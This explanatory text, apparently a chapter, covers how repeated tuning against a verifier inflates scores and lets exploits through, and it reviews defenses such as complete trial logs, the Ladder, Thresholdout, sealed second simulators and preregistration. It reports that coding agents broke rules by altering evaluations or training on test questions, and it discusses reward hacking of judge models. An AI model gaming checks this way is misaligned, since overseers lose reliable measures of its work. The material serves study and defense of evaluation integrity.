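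In 84 of the runs in *Hearsay* (2026), the AI agent's only network connection led to a proxy, a server that records requests and passes them on. The researchers also retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and published them beside the proxy's, with a script to compare the two byte by byte. A tank developer can make a rougher check against the provider's bills. If the provider charged for 60 batches of controllers and the log has 40, the other 20 need an explanation.

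### What each entry contains

These invented entries cover two changes to the tank's prompt and one change to the verifier:

| Field | Trial 22 | Trial 23 | Trial 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:12 | 3 March, 11:40 | 4 March, 09:05 |
| Based on | Trial 19 | Trial 22 | Trial 23 |
| Configuration hash | 7c1e90 | b40a6d | b40a6d |
| Prompt text | "Keep the pressure within the limits. Vent earlier on hot days." | The same, plus "Use the full pressure range." | Same as trial 23 |
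| Seed | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Verifier version | 1.3 (100 days) | 1.3 (100 days) | 1.4 (day 17 removed) |
| Candidates scored | 50 | 50 | The same 50 again |
| Best score | 91 of 100 days | 97 of 100 days | 97 of 99 days |
| What was shown, and to whom | All scores and the failed days, to the developer | Best score only, to the developer | Best score only, to the developer |
| Decision | Keep the sentence about heat | Keep the new line, because the best score rose by six days | Use version 1.4 from now on |

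A real log would repeat the full prompt for every trial, because the hash lets anyone check whether two trials used identical settings but doesn't show what changed if they didn't. The row on what the developer saw records whether a trial revealed only a score or also the failed days. The server can fill in everything except the decision, and it can refuse the next request until the developer enters one.

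In trial 24, the score rose from 97% to 98% although the generator hadn't changed. Without the verifier version, this would look like progress.

The "Based on" row follows the experiment store in *RSI-Master*, which links each experiment to the ones it continued from and never removes a record. If someone times the tank's valve after trial 40, they can use this row to trace the late-venting controllers back to the line added in trial 23 and find every later configuration that inherited it, which they couldn't do with only a count of trials. If the log also keeps the controllers, they can rescore all of them with a corrected simulator.

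### Evidence against selective reporting

The audit rules in *RSI-Master* list the minimum evidence for judging whether a developer ran many trials and presented only the good ones: the complete list of trials, timestamps, the sequence of scores, the selection rule, and the mean as well as the maximum. The timestamps show whether the developer wrote the selection rule before or after seeing the scores, and the mean shows how unusual the best trial was. The rules permit both reporting every repeat and choosing the seeds in advance.

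*Position* proposes a weaker requirement: authors would submit logs of the experiments behind their paper's claims, and reviewers would check that the numbers match. This confirms that the reported runs took place. But a developer who tried 40 configurations could submit an authentic log of the best one and leave out the other 39, so a reviewer of the tank project should ask for a list of every configuration tried.

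Some evidence suggests that AI agents break fewer rules in a controlled, recorded environment. *RSI-Master* compared two coding agents with and without its environment, and measured the share of submissions that broke at least one rule, for example by changing the evaluation or training on test questions. The share fell from 8.2% to 4.7% with Claude Code and from 32.9% to 10.5% with Codex. The environment also restricted what the agents could do, so we can't tell how much the records contributed. A language model audited the submissions, and people rechecked only the violations it found, so they wouldn't have caught any it missed.

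### A threshold calculated from the log

Software can also use the log to determine how good a result has to be, as Gençay's trading system does. Its AI agent can build strategies only by calling a fixed set of tools, and a single function evaluates every valid strategy and adds it to the log. The system rejects invalid strategies before scoring them, so they don't count as trials.

The threshold is the standard deviation of the logged Sharpe ratios multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of trials and comes from the expected-maximum formula. In the 102-trial search, the threshold ended at 1.21, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.48. With the same standard deviation, it would have been about 0.75 after ten trials and 1.84 after 10,000. For a single strategy specified in advance, the threshold is zero.

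The best strategy in that search had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, which was above the threshold, but it failed because five years of returns give too rough an estimate of the ratio for the required 95% confidence.

A strict threshold can also reject strategies that make money. In five further searches of 18 trials each, the system rejected all five winners, although each was profitable in the held-back years, with ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. Rejecting them lost little, because buying and holding the stocks had a ratio of 0.60 over the same years.

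In the sequel, Gençay applied the threshold during the search instead of afterwards. A strategy became the current winner only if it beat the previous best and cleared the threshold at that moment. The system then rechecked the final winner against the whole log. Of 37 searches held to the threshold, 36 reported "no certifiable discovery". All 16 control searches, which had no threshold, reported a strategy.

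The held-back data provided no evidence that the rejections were wrong. In all 53 searches, the 95% confidence interval for the selected strategy's ratio included zero, even for the one strategy that passed. But the intervals typically extended to about 0.9 in either direction, so they rule out only very good strategies. Gençay also didn't test the threshold on a strategy known to work, so the experiment can't measure how often it would reject one.

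The log also made it possible to stop searches early. In three searches, the system stopped once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. This took eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80, and the results weren't clearly worse than those of full searches.

About 100 trials amounted to as few as six to eight independent ones because the searches kept producing similar strategies. In the full-length searches with GPT-4.1, more than 60% of strategies had returns with a correlation of at least 0.95 to those of an earlier strategy. Using the effective number of trials would have lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36, so the full count made the threshold stricter than it needed to be to account for luck.

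Both papers are preprints by a single independent researcher, who has tested his own system only on financial data. Keeping a complete log also didn't expose the planted oracle.

### Padding the log

A threshold that depends on the log gives the search a way to lower it. Gençay shows this by adding one mediocre trial, whose score exactly equals the average, to a log of N trials. The sum of squared deviations from the average stays the same, but the software now divides it by a larger number. The standard deviation therefore falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N). The factor for the number of trials grows roughly with √(2 ln N), so it rises by only about 1/(2N ln N). The net change in the threshold, as a fraction of its size, is

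−(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

which is negative once the log has three or more trials.

On the tank, suppose the first 30 configurations have an average pass rate of 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The factor for 30 trials is 2.07, so the threshold is 30% plus 20.7 points, or about 51%. The developer then tries 30 small variations of an average prompt, and each passes exactly 30% of the time. The factor rises to 2.35 for 60 trials, but the standard deviation falls to 7.0 points, so the threshold drops to about 46%. A configuration that scored 48% in the first week now clears the threshold, although nobody has learned anything new about it. This can happen without the developer intending it, because trying many small edits is a normal way to tune a prompt.

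Gençay proposes two defenses:

- **A minimum spread.** The software never uses a standard deviation below a value fixed before the search. Gençay took this value from the logs of eight earlier searches.
- **A threshold that never falls.** The software keeps the highest threshold reached so far, whatever later trials do to the spread.

For the tank, a natural minimum is 6.5 points, the standard error of a test on 50 controllers. If padding continued, this minimum would let the threshold fall to about 46%, while the rule against falling would hold it at 51%.

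In Gençay's padding test, which used 12 recorded searches, the minimum spread reduced the median fall in the threshold from 0.18 to 0.05, and the rule against lowering the threshold prevented any fall. After the padding, a strategy cleared the unprotected threshold in four of the 12 searches. With either defense, this happened in one. But under the rule against lowering the threshold, unusual strategies can raise it permanently because they widen the spread, so a search that already has a promising candidate does better by trying safe variations than by exploring.

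It isn't clear that AI agents would pad a log on their own. The share of near-copies was 69% when Gençay showed the model the current threshold, 65% when it saw only raw performance, and 64% when it saw a threshold that couldn't fall. The differences are in the expected direction, but each figure comes from only three searches.

### Reporting the record as a curve

Few readers will go through 40 log entries, so the report needs a summary. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a curve that shows the expected best score after one trial, two trials and so on, up to the number in the log. Developers can compute it from the logged scores without running new experiments.

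Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, applied the idea to control programs that learn from recorded data. Developers usually train several versions with different hyperparameters, run them all in a simulator and report the best. One of the tasks was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. These are the expected best scores for two methods, behavioral cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, and a more elaborate one called CQL:

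| Versions tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – | – |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 |

CQL's best score was 2,832 in 30 attempts, and cloning's was 2,179 in three. The usual report would give only those scores. But cloning was ahead when each method had one, two or three attempts, and nobody ran enough versions of cloning to know how it would have scored with 30.

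The row for cloning is short enough to work out by hand. The published figures imply that its three versions scored about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. A developer who tries one at random should expect the average, 1,794. A developer who tries two could pick any of three pairs. Two pairs include the version that scored 2,179, and the best score in the third is 1,813, so the expected best score is (2 × 2,179 + 1,813)/3, or 2,057. A developer who tries all three gets 2,179.

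For a longer log, sort the B scores from lowest to highest, x₁ to x_B. The expected best of n trials is then

Σ xᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

where (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that n random picks from the log all fall among the i lowest scores. This is the formula from *Show Your Work*, and it lets the same trial be picked more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, pointed out that its estimates are too low on average, and derived an unbiased version that picks each trial at most once. The calculation by hand did the same. With repeats allowed, the figure for two versions of cloning would be 1,969 instead of 2,057. The Hopper figures match the version without repeats, although Kurenkov and Kolesnikov present the original formula.

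Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the original formula is biased but still recommended it. In simulations with 30 trials, its estimates were closer to the truth because they varied less from one log to the next. It also led to the worse of two real models being chosen less often. With 100 trials, the formulas give similar curves, so naming the formula in the report matters more than which one is used.

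The curve is valid only if the trials were random draws, like 40 configurations picked at random from a list fixed in advance. If the developer learned from each score, the last ten configurations will probably be better than the first ten, and shuffling them gives the wrong answer. Dodge and colleagues call manual tuning the least reproducible kind of search, because different people make different decisions. To get a true expected curve, several people would have to repeat the whole tuning process. It is easier to plot the best score so far in the order the trials were run. Gençay does this and draws the threshold on the same plot, so readers can see whether the best score kept up with the threshold as the number of trials grew.

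Neither plot separates real improvement from luck or exploits. The report should also give the totals next to the curve, for example 100 candidates in the final run and 2,000 during tuning.

### What the log misses

The log covers only what passes through the server, and a developer can learn about the verifier in other ways.

- **Earlier projects.** Even a team that copies no old settings may remember from last year's tuning that aggressive venting scores well.
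- **Private copies.** If the simulator is on someone's laptop, that person can try ten prompts in an evening and submit only the best one to the server. The log will show a single trial with an impressive score.
- **Other people's results.** If 20 teams use the same public simulator and one publishes a prompt that works well, anyone who copies it benefits from the selection among all 20 teams' trials.

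The developer can put some of this in an opening entry describing what the team already knew and where its starting prompt came from. Gençay's useful rule for inherited trials with missing scores is to include them in the count but not in the spread. In those searches, counting them this way could only raise the threshold. For the tank, writing "about 30 earlier trials, scores lost" is far better than leaving them out. No such entry can cover everything, because people don't always remember where an idea came from.

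### A log held by someone else

A developer who controls the log can edit it. Gençay's software recalculates every threshold and decision from the recorded scores, so a careless deletion would leave later entries that don't match the recalculated values. But if someone rewrote the whole log consistently, it would pass this check.

An append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, makes this harder if an outside party holds it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends one based on a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single code remains. Anyone who has kept last week's code can check that this week's log contains last week's entries unchanged.

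*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a signature for each experiment. The signature ties the reported scores to hashes of the code and configuration, a fingerprint of the hardware and a record of the computing used. A service with no stake in the paper's acceptance holds the signing key, and the data never leave the author's machine. The signature is strong evidence that a particular run produced a particular score, but a developer could still sign only the best-scoring run.

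The burden depends on how much the outside party does. Sending it one code a day takes almost no effort and reveals no prompts. The code shows that nobody changed the entries after that day, but not that the developer entered every trial. If the outside party receives each entry before the server releases the score, the developer can't drop bad trials at the end of the day. But tuning then stops whenever the connection fails, and the company has to encrypt its prompts or trust the outside party with them.

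To rule out private copies, the outside party would have to hold the only copy of the verifier and run it. The company would have to hand over its simulator, pay for the computing and wait for results. Even then, the developer who built the simulator would know how its valve works.

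## Limiting what developers can learn from the verifier

A complete log shows how much a developer could have learned from the verifier but doesn't reduce it. A project can limit this learning, for example by capping the number of trials, hiding small changes in the score or keeping a second verifier sealed until tuning ends. Every limit also deprives the developer of some useful feedback, and most protect much better against lucky scores than against a faulty simulator.

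### A quota of trials

With a quota, the server that runs the verifier scores a fixed number of configurations, say ten, then refuses further requests. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, sets a similar limit. It scores competitors' predictions against hidden answers and updates a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015) report in *The Ladder* that Kaggle mainly restricts how often people can submit and, to some extent, how precise the published scores are. Kaggle ranks the final entries on a separate set of answers, and Dwork and colleagues note that this frequently reveals significant overfitting to the public set.

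A quota on submissions slows overfitting but doesn't stop it. Blum and Hardt observe that under Kaggle's system the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions can double it.

A quota also gives some protection against exploits. In the earlier example, one of 40 prompts produced one exploit per 100 candidates, and choosing among all 40 by score put an exploit in the final run 26% of the time. If the developer may try only ten of the prompts, the risk falls to about 7%, mostly because the bad prompt probably isn't among the ten. The developer will probably also miss the best prompt.

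A quota counts requests but ignores how much each one reveals, and a private copy of the simulator defeats it altogether.

The textbook alternative is to use new test cases for every trial, but when cases are scarce, each trial gets few of them. A team with 2,000 days of recorded weather could give each of 40 trials only 50 days, and the standard error of a 90% pass rate would rise from 0.7 points to 4.2. Dwork and colleagues show that adding random noise to each answer makes it safer to reuse the same cases. The data needed for m adaptive questions then grows roughly with √m instead of m.

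But the tank's verifier is a simulator, so it can generate as many new days of weather as the team is willing to compute. If every trial uses new days, the developer can't tune to particular ones, however many trials there are. The winner's score will still be too high because it was the best of many, but rerunning the winner once on new days corrects that.

### Showing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, sets no limit on submissions. It restricts the feedback instead, by showing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. They describe it in terms of errors, where lower is better. For scores, where higher is better, it works like this:

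1. Choose a step size η, such as two percentage points.
2. Score each new submission on the same fixed test cases.
3. If the score beats the last one shown by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and show it.
4. Otherwise, show the previous score again.

Here is the Ladder with a two-point step in five invented trials on the tank:

| Trial | Actual score | Score needed | Score shown |
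|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3% | any | 82% |
| 2 | 83.1% | above 84% | 82% |
| 3 | 84.9% | above 84% | 84% |
| 4 (late-venting controller) | 97.2% | above 86% | 98% |
| 5 (sound controller) | 88.5% | above 100% | 98% |

After trial 2, the developer knows only that the change wasn't a clear improvement. The score could have been 83% or zero. This stops the developer from testing 40 useless sentences and keeping the 20 or so that each happened to add a point, because the developer never sees one-point gains.

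The proof relies on how little the developer learns. Scores run from 0 to 1 and each improvement is about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η of them. Someone could write down the whole history by listing which trials improved and what the Ladder showed, and a short history can lead to relatively few final designs. For n test cases and t trials, this gives

P(|score shown − best true score so far| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1)

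With the best choice of η, the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of n and depends on the number of trials only through its logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than √(ln k/n) for k submissions, even if the competitor wrote them all in advance.

The Ladder's bound is less useful for a person who runs 40 trials than for a script that runs thousands. Suppose the tank's team wants the score shown to be within ten points of the truth with 95% confidence. The Ladder's bound requires about 31,000 simulated days for 40 trials and 39,000 for 400. If the developer saw every score to the nearest 0.1%, the earlier description-length bound would require about 14,000 days for 40 trials and 138,000 for 400. The Ladder's bound therefore requires fewer days only after about 100 trials.

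These are worst cases. Blum and Hardt also ran two experiments with a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. In one, they submitted entries designed to bias the leaderboard as much as possible. Kaggle's scores quickly became less accurate, while the Ladder's were only slightly biased. In the other, they replayed real submissions from a Kaggle competition and got a leaderboard very close to the original. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

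*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate by adding randomness to the algorithm. The error now shrinks as 1/n^0.4, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with eight times for the original. The paper notes that the setting includes hyperparameter tuning and deciding when to stop training, since both only require finding the best of a series of models.

The basic guarantee assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds. Five colleagues who tune the same tank controller through separate accounts and share their scores would need about five times as many days of data.

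### Checking against hidden cases

Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, lets a developer study one set of test cases freely and uses a hidden set to check for overfitting. On the tank, these would be development days and hidden days. For each controller the developer submits, the software does the following:

1. It calculates the controller's average score on both sets.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as four points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
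3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the score on the development days.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the score on the hidden days, again with noise, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the two scores agree, the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden days. The noise ensures that no single hidden day has much effect on any answer. This property, called differential privacy, prevents the developer from gradually working out which days are easy.

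For m submissions, a tolerance of τ and a failure probability of β, all answers are within τ of the truth until the budget B runs out, provided the number of hidden cases is at least of order

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min(B, √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The number of submissions can therefore be very large if few of them overfit. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem and the remedy on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier that combined 500 of them by vote. Its accuracy appeared to be over 63% on both sets but was 50% on fresh examples.

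The 63% follows from a short calculation. By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 variables pass the analyst's filter, with an average correlation of about 0.015. Together they shift the vote toward the right label by 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6. The vote's standard deviation is √500, or 22.4, so the shift is about a third of a standard deviation, and the vote is right about 63% of the time. No single variable looks suspicious, and the analyst used the holdout set only to confirm each one.

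When Thresholdout controlled access to the holdout set, the same analyst no longer overfitted to it. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points, the threshold. In another experiment, where 20 of the variables really were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say the proof's values aren't meant to be used directly. For 40 submissions, a budget of ten and a tolerance of ten points, the theorem would require about 12 million hidden days.

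Their simpler algorithm, SparseValidate, is more realistic for a small project. It answers only yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the score on the hidden days more than five points below the score on the development days?", and stops after a fixed number of alarms (yes answers). With 40 questions and at most three alarms, there are 10,701 possible sets of answers instead of 2^40. By the same calculation as before, about 610 hidden days are enough to be 95% sure that the final controller's score on them is less than ten points too high, compared with 150 for a test used only once.

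### Why hidden days don't expose the valve

Both algorithms assume that the test cases are a random sample from the conditions that matter. They guarantee that the reported score is close to the average over all such cases. For the tank, those cases are all the days the simulator could generate, and the valve always opens instantly in the simulator.

A late-venting controller might pass 97% of the development days and 97% of the hidden days. Because the two scores match, Thresholdout returns 97% and uses none of its budget. This is the correct behavior, because 97% is the controller's true score in the simulator.

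The Ladder may even favor exploits, because it hides small gains and shows large ones. Small gains are often luck but may also be modest real improvements, while large gains on a mature design are more likely to be exploits. In the table, the exploit in trial 4 also set a record that no sound controller can beat, so the developer would learn nothing from any later trial.

### A second verifier, kept sealed

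The project needs a second verifier with different errors to catch the late-venting controller before a real-world test. The developer can tune against the development verifier without restriction. Someone else then scores the final controller once with a held-out verifier, against a pass mark set in advance. The final controller can't have been tuned to the held-out verifier's errors unless the development verifier shares them.

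This approach requires building and maintaining a second simulator, and it fails wherever the two simulators are wrong in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies this problem for language models that judge answers. It divides each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the judges reduces only the specific parts. Disagreement between judges also reveals only those parts, so judges that share an error can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

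Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the verifiers' scores alone. If a design's true quality were higher by some amount and the shared error lower by the same amount, every verifier's score would stay the same. For example, five simulators might all give a controller 97% because it is good, or because it is bad and all five use the same faulty valve equation. Only outside evidence, such as a stopwatch reading, can distinguish the two cases.

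In tests on real judges, four counted as only about 1.5 independent ones. On mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, averaging five judges still made the chosen answers' scores less inflated and improved the answers' quality by about three percentage points over a typical single judge. But the five-judge average picked a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. The models were small and the generator rarely answered correctly, so these figures may not carry over to stronger systems.

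Choosing a judge from another model family doesn't guarantee independence or quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions. The result of a held-out check on the open-ended questions would therefore have depended on which judge the developer picked.

Before the second simulator is sealed, someone other than the developer can check whether it misses the same faults as the first. They could write a dozen controllers with known faults, such as venting late, ignoring a stuck gauge or running the pump too long, and see which ones each simulator passes. The check covers only the faults they think of, and any fault that both simulators miss needs a measurement on the real tank.

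A held-out verifier also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the controller fails and the developer revises it and submits again, the second simulator has become part of the tuning. If each new exploit of the development verifier has a 10% chance of getting past the held-out one, then over five independent attempts the chance that at least one gets through is 41%.

### Fixing the choices in advance

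Preregistration means writing down the plan before seeing any results. For the tank, the developer would list all 40 configurations, the number of test candidates for each, the rule for choosing a winner and the budget for the final run. The developer would then deposit the list with a third party before the verifier scores anything.

Writing the list of controllers in advance removes adaptive tuning, so the calculations for fixed lists apply. For a ten-point margin, 334 simulated days are enough for the best of 40 controllers on such a list, compared with about 14,000 for 40 rounds in which the developer sees each score. Choosing the best of the 40 still inflates its score, but a reader can calculate by how much. Fixing the list doesn't make the bad prompt any less likely to win.

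The drawback of a preregistered plan is that the developer can't learn from the first trial before writing the second. The developer can also write the plan after weeks of undisclosed tuning on the same simulator. Preregistration works in psychology because the participants haven't yet given any data, but a developer can run a private test on a simulator or a language model at any time.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this for researchers who use language models to label data. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, then registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released afterward, so the researcher can't have tuned the analysis to that model.

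They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which should be none. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be half the time. They ran 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a configuration as a "hack" if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether each hack would also have worked on the next model released. On that model, 17 of the 23 review hacks and 32 of the 44 diary hacks failed.

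Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

Counting the cells in their published results suggests that the protocol is better at stopping lucky configurations than ones that mislead every model. On the diaries, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration passed the 53% mark, and hacks carried over to the next model 27% of the time. A configuration that had just worked was thus hardly more likely to work again than any other, as we would expect if it had passed by luck. A fair coin would give at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. On the reviews, 12% of combinations passed the mark, but 26% of hacks carried over, so some of those configurations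 probably did push different models in the same direction.

The protocol held up fairly well against strategic choices. At least 60% of hacks still failed when a simulated researcher registered either the configuration with the highest result on the current model or the one that had worked most often across all models so far. The protocol detected real effects about as often as a repeat test on the same model did. The median wait for the next model would have been about ten days.

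Waiting for a newer model without registering anything wouldn't have helped, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher could also register many plans in private and report the one that works. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries have some defenses against this, such as blocking near-duplicates or making every plan public after a delay. Their evidence comes from two yes-or-no labeling tasks with 100 items each.

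For the tank, the equivalent of Thomas and colleagues' experiment is to commit to a controller before the next version of the simulator exists, ideally a version based on new measurements. The language model in their experiment was the measuring instrument, so it corresponds to the tank's verifier. Registering a prompt for the next generator would leave the old simulator in place, and a prompt that asks for the full pressure range would probably get late-venting controllers from the new generator too.

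### Drawing the configuration at random

Under the strictest option, the developer does not use the verifier's scores to choose the configuration. The developer declares a set of configurations, then picks one for the final run using a random number that nobody on the project controls, such as the result of a public lottery held after the declaration. The verifier's scores then affect only the choice among the final candidates, and the reported budget covers that choice.

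With the 40 prompts, this reduces the risk of an exploit in the final run from 26% to 1.7%, because the bad prompt is no more likely to be drawn than any other. It also gives up any gain from tuning.

A compromise is to score all 40, then draw at random from the ten best. This is the principle of the quantilizer, applied to configurations. No configuration can then be more than four times as likely to be chosen as in a draw from the full set. The table compares the options, using the earlier illustration in which the configurations' observed pass rates averaged 30% with a standard deviation of ten points:

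| How the developer chooses | Risk of an exploit in the final run | True pass rate of the chosen configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 40 | 26% | 43% |
| Best of 10 picked blindly | 7% | 39% |
| Random draw from the top 10 of 40 | 4% | 37% |
| Random draw from all 40 | 1.7% | 30% |

The two columns come from separate examples, so they show the tradeoff only roughly. In these examples, drawing from the top ten keeps about half of the real gain from tuning and removes most of the added risk.

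All of this depends on when the developer wrote the list. If the 40 configurations came from a month of tuning, most may contain the line about the full pressure range, and a random draw will probably pick one that does. The developer must also draw only once, because drawing again after disliking the result is a way of choosing.

### How a regulator combines the limits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with software that marks possible tumors and other abnormalities on medical images. Test images with confirmed diagnoses are hard to collect, so companies want to reuse them. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for companies that make such software, warns that repeated use of a test set can tune an algorithm to it, intentionally or not.

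If the algorithm is new, or the company has trained it since the last test, the FDA encourages testing on newly acquired, independent cases. A company that wants to reuse cases should show that this doesn't introduce unreasonable bias. The guidance recommends these controls:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- Retire images from outdated equipment or methods.
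- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times a case can be used.
- Keep the images and detailed results behind a "firewall", so that the algorithm's developers see only summary results.
- Log every use of the data, with the person, the test conditions and the summary results.
- Recruit new readers (the clinicians who interpret the images) for each new study with readers.

The company should also keep an audit trail of how much it has used the same cases to test other versions, including results it never reported. If it reuses cases, it should report results separately for reused and unused cases. A higher score on the reused cases would suggest that the algorithm has become tuned to them.

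The guidance is nonbinding and uses "should" to mean a recommendation. It gives no number for the "small fixed limit". It shows what a regulator considers reasonable, but provides no evidence of how many companies comply or how much bias the controls remove.

The confirmed diagnoses also give the FDA's test an advantage over the tank's simulator. For many of the images, a biopsy or later examination shows whether the abnormality was real, so new cases add facts about patients. Simulating more days only produces more output from the same equations.

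### The case for detailed feedback

Developers can reasonably object that they need to see failures to fix them. The sentence about heat, for example, came from a list of failed days. A developer who sees only "no clear improvement" wouldn't learn that controllers fail on hot afternoons, or that the code passes the pressure in the wrong units.

Reducing the feedback to a single number limits overfitting, but it can also hide exploits, and it removes the best chance of spotting a fault in the simulator. A plot of the late-venting controller's pressure shows it climbing to the limit and stopping abruptly as the valve opens. An engineer who has worked with real valves would probably notice that immediately, but a developer who sees only "97%" has no reason to look.

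The objection is a strong reason not to restrict the development verifier, but it applies much less to sealing a second one. Thresholdout already works this way, since the developer can examine the development cases in full. The FDA's firewall also leaves developers free to study their own training images. If a project has only one verifier and can't generate new cases, the conflict remains, but someone outside the tuning team could read the detailed logs and report simulator faults to the developer without revealing which controllers pass on which days.

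### A plan for the storage tank

The tank's team can generate any number of simulated days, measure the real equipment and run perhaps 20 days of tests on the real tank. The Ladder and Thresholdout would add little here, because using new weather for each trial already guards against lucky results. If the team had only a few hundred days of recorded weather, yes-or-no checks with a limit on alarms would be the better choice.

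The team's main risk is an error in the development simulator, so most of the effort should go into building a second, held-out simulator. An engineer outside the tuning team times the valve, measures how fast the pump fills the tank and checks the gauge against a reference. The engineer uses these measurements to build the held-out simulator, without copying equations from the development simulator. Any fault found in the development simulator should be corrected before tuning starts, because tuning would otherwise train the generator to exploit it.

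The developer then tunes freely for a month, with full logs, plots and new weather for each trial. There is no quota, but the server records everything. Before the final run, the developer registers the chosen configuration, the budget of 100 candidates and a pass mark with the engineer. The engineer then scores one controller, once, on 1,000 new days in the held-out simulator. The pass mark might be 90% of those days, where the standard error is about one percentage point.

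The protection from the held-out test depends on how much the simulators overlap. After a month of free tuning, the final run may well contain an exploit, as it almost certainly did after configuration 23. If one exploit in five also passes the held-out test, the chance of accepting one could still be as high as 20%. The engineer therefore measures the equipment first and runs the 20 days on the real tank after the held-out test, with a person ready to shut off the pump.

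A team that can't build a second simulator should instead restrict its own choices by writing its 40 prompts before scoring any of them, publishing the list and drawing the final prompt at random from the ten highest-scoring. The controller would probably be somewhat worse, but the exploit risk in the example would be about 4%.

If the controller fails the held-out test, the team reports the failure and can then study it in any detail. From that point the second simulator belongs to the development side, so the next controller needs a new sealed test, such as a simulator with further measurements or the real tank.

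## Checking a claim when no record was kept

An outside reviewer usually has much less information than the tank team's engineer. The company sends a design, the verifier's score and a final search budget such as "best of 100", but no trial log. The reviewer can't recover the log, but can ask the company what it tried, look for traces of those trials, rerun the search and work out how much hidden selection there could have been without invalidating the claim. That order is sensible because asking takes little effort and the answers determine what the later steps have to cover.

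### Asking the developer

The conference audit in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) also begins with the authors, who fill in a checklist of which results their code should reproduce and under what conditions. An AI agent then compares the code with the paper, runs what it can and lists the results it couldn't verify.

That checklist covers the results in the paper. A reviewer looking for hidden selection also has to ask about the discarded ones:

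- How many configurations did the verifier score before the final run, and with how many candidates each?
- Which of them did the developer write before seeing any scores?
- Did the developer see only a score, or also the failed cases?
- Where did the starting prompt come from?
- Which job histories, bills and old versions of the code still exist?

"About 30, but I didn't count" is a useful answer. "Only a handful" needs a follow-up question about combinations and seeds.

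### Code history and computing bills

A project's total computing time gives a rough idea of how large an unrecorded search was. *IADR* (2026), a paper on a neural network that simulates moving surfaces, lists training runs that took about 284 hours on one graphics processor. It reports more than 2,900 hours for the whole project, including architecture searches, tuning of the rival methods and failed runs. One training run of the new method took 16 hours, so the other 2,600 hours were enough for about 160 more. The real number could be higher if the early trials were short, or much lower because some of the time went to tuning rival methods, which also makes the comparison fairer. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, with about 200 hours for the published experiments and 300 for the project.

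Both papers reported these totals voluntarily in answer to a checklist, and many projects won't have them. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, requires a compute reporting form for 2026 submissions, but authors must complete only its hardware section. *ReuScope* (2026), a study of data reuse in medical imaging, reports 423 runs and about 119 hours, but says that the team didn't fully record its preliminary and failed runs.

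Code history has similar gaps. Developers often try several prompts between saved versions, and many tidy the history before publishing it. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) describes its repository as a curated snapshot, but the repository includes a file that records what the researcher had already observed each time the plan changed. That file helps a reviewer more than a long list of code edits would.

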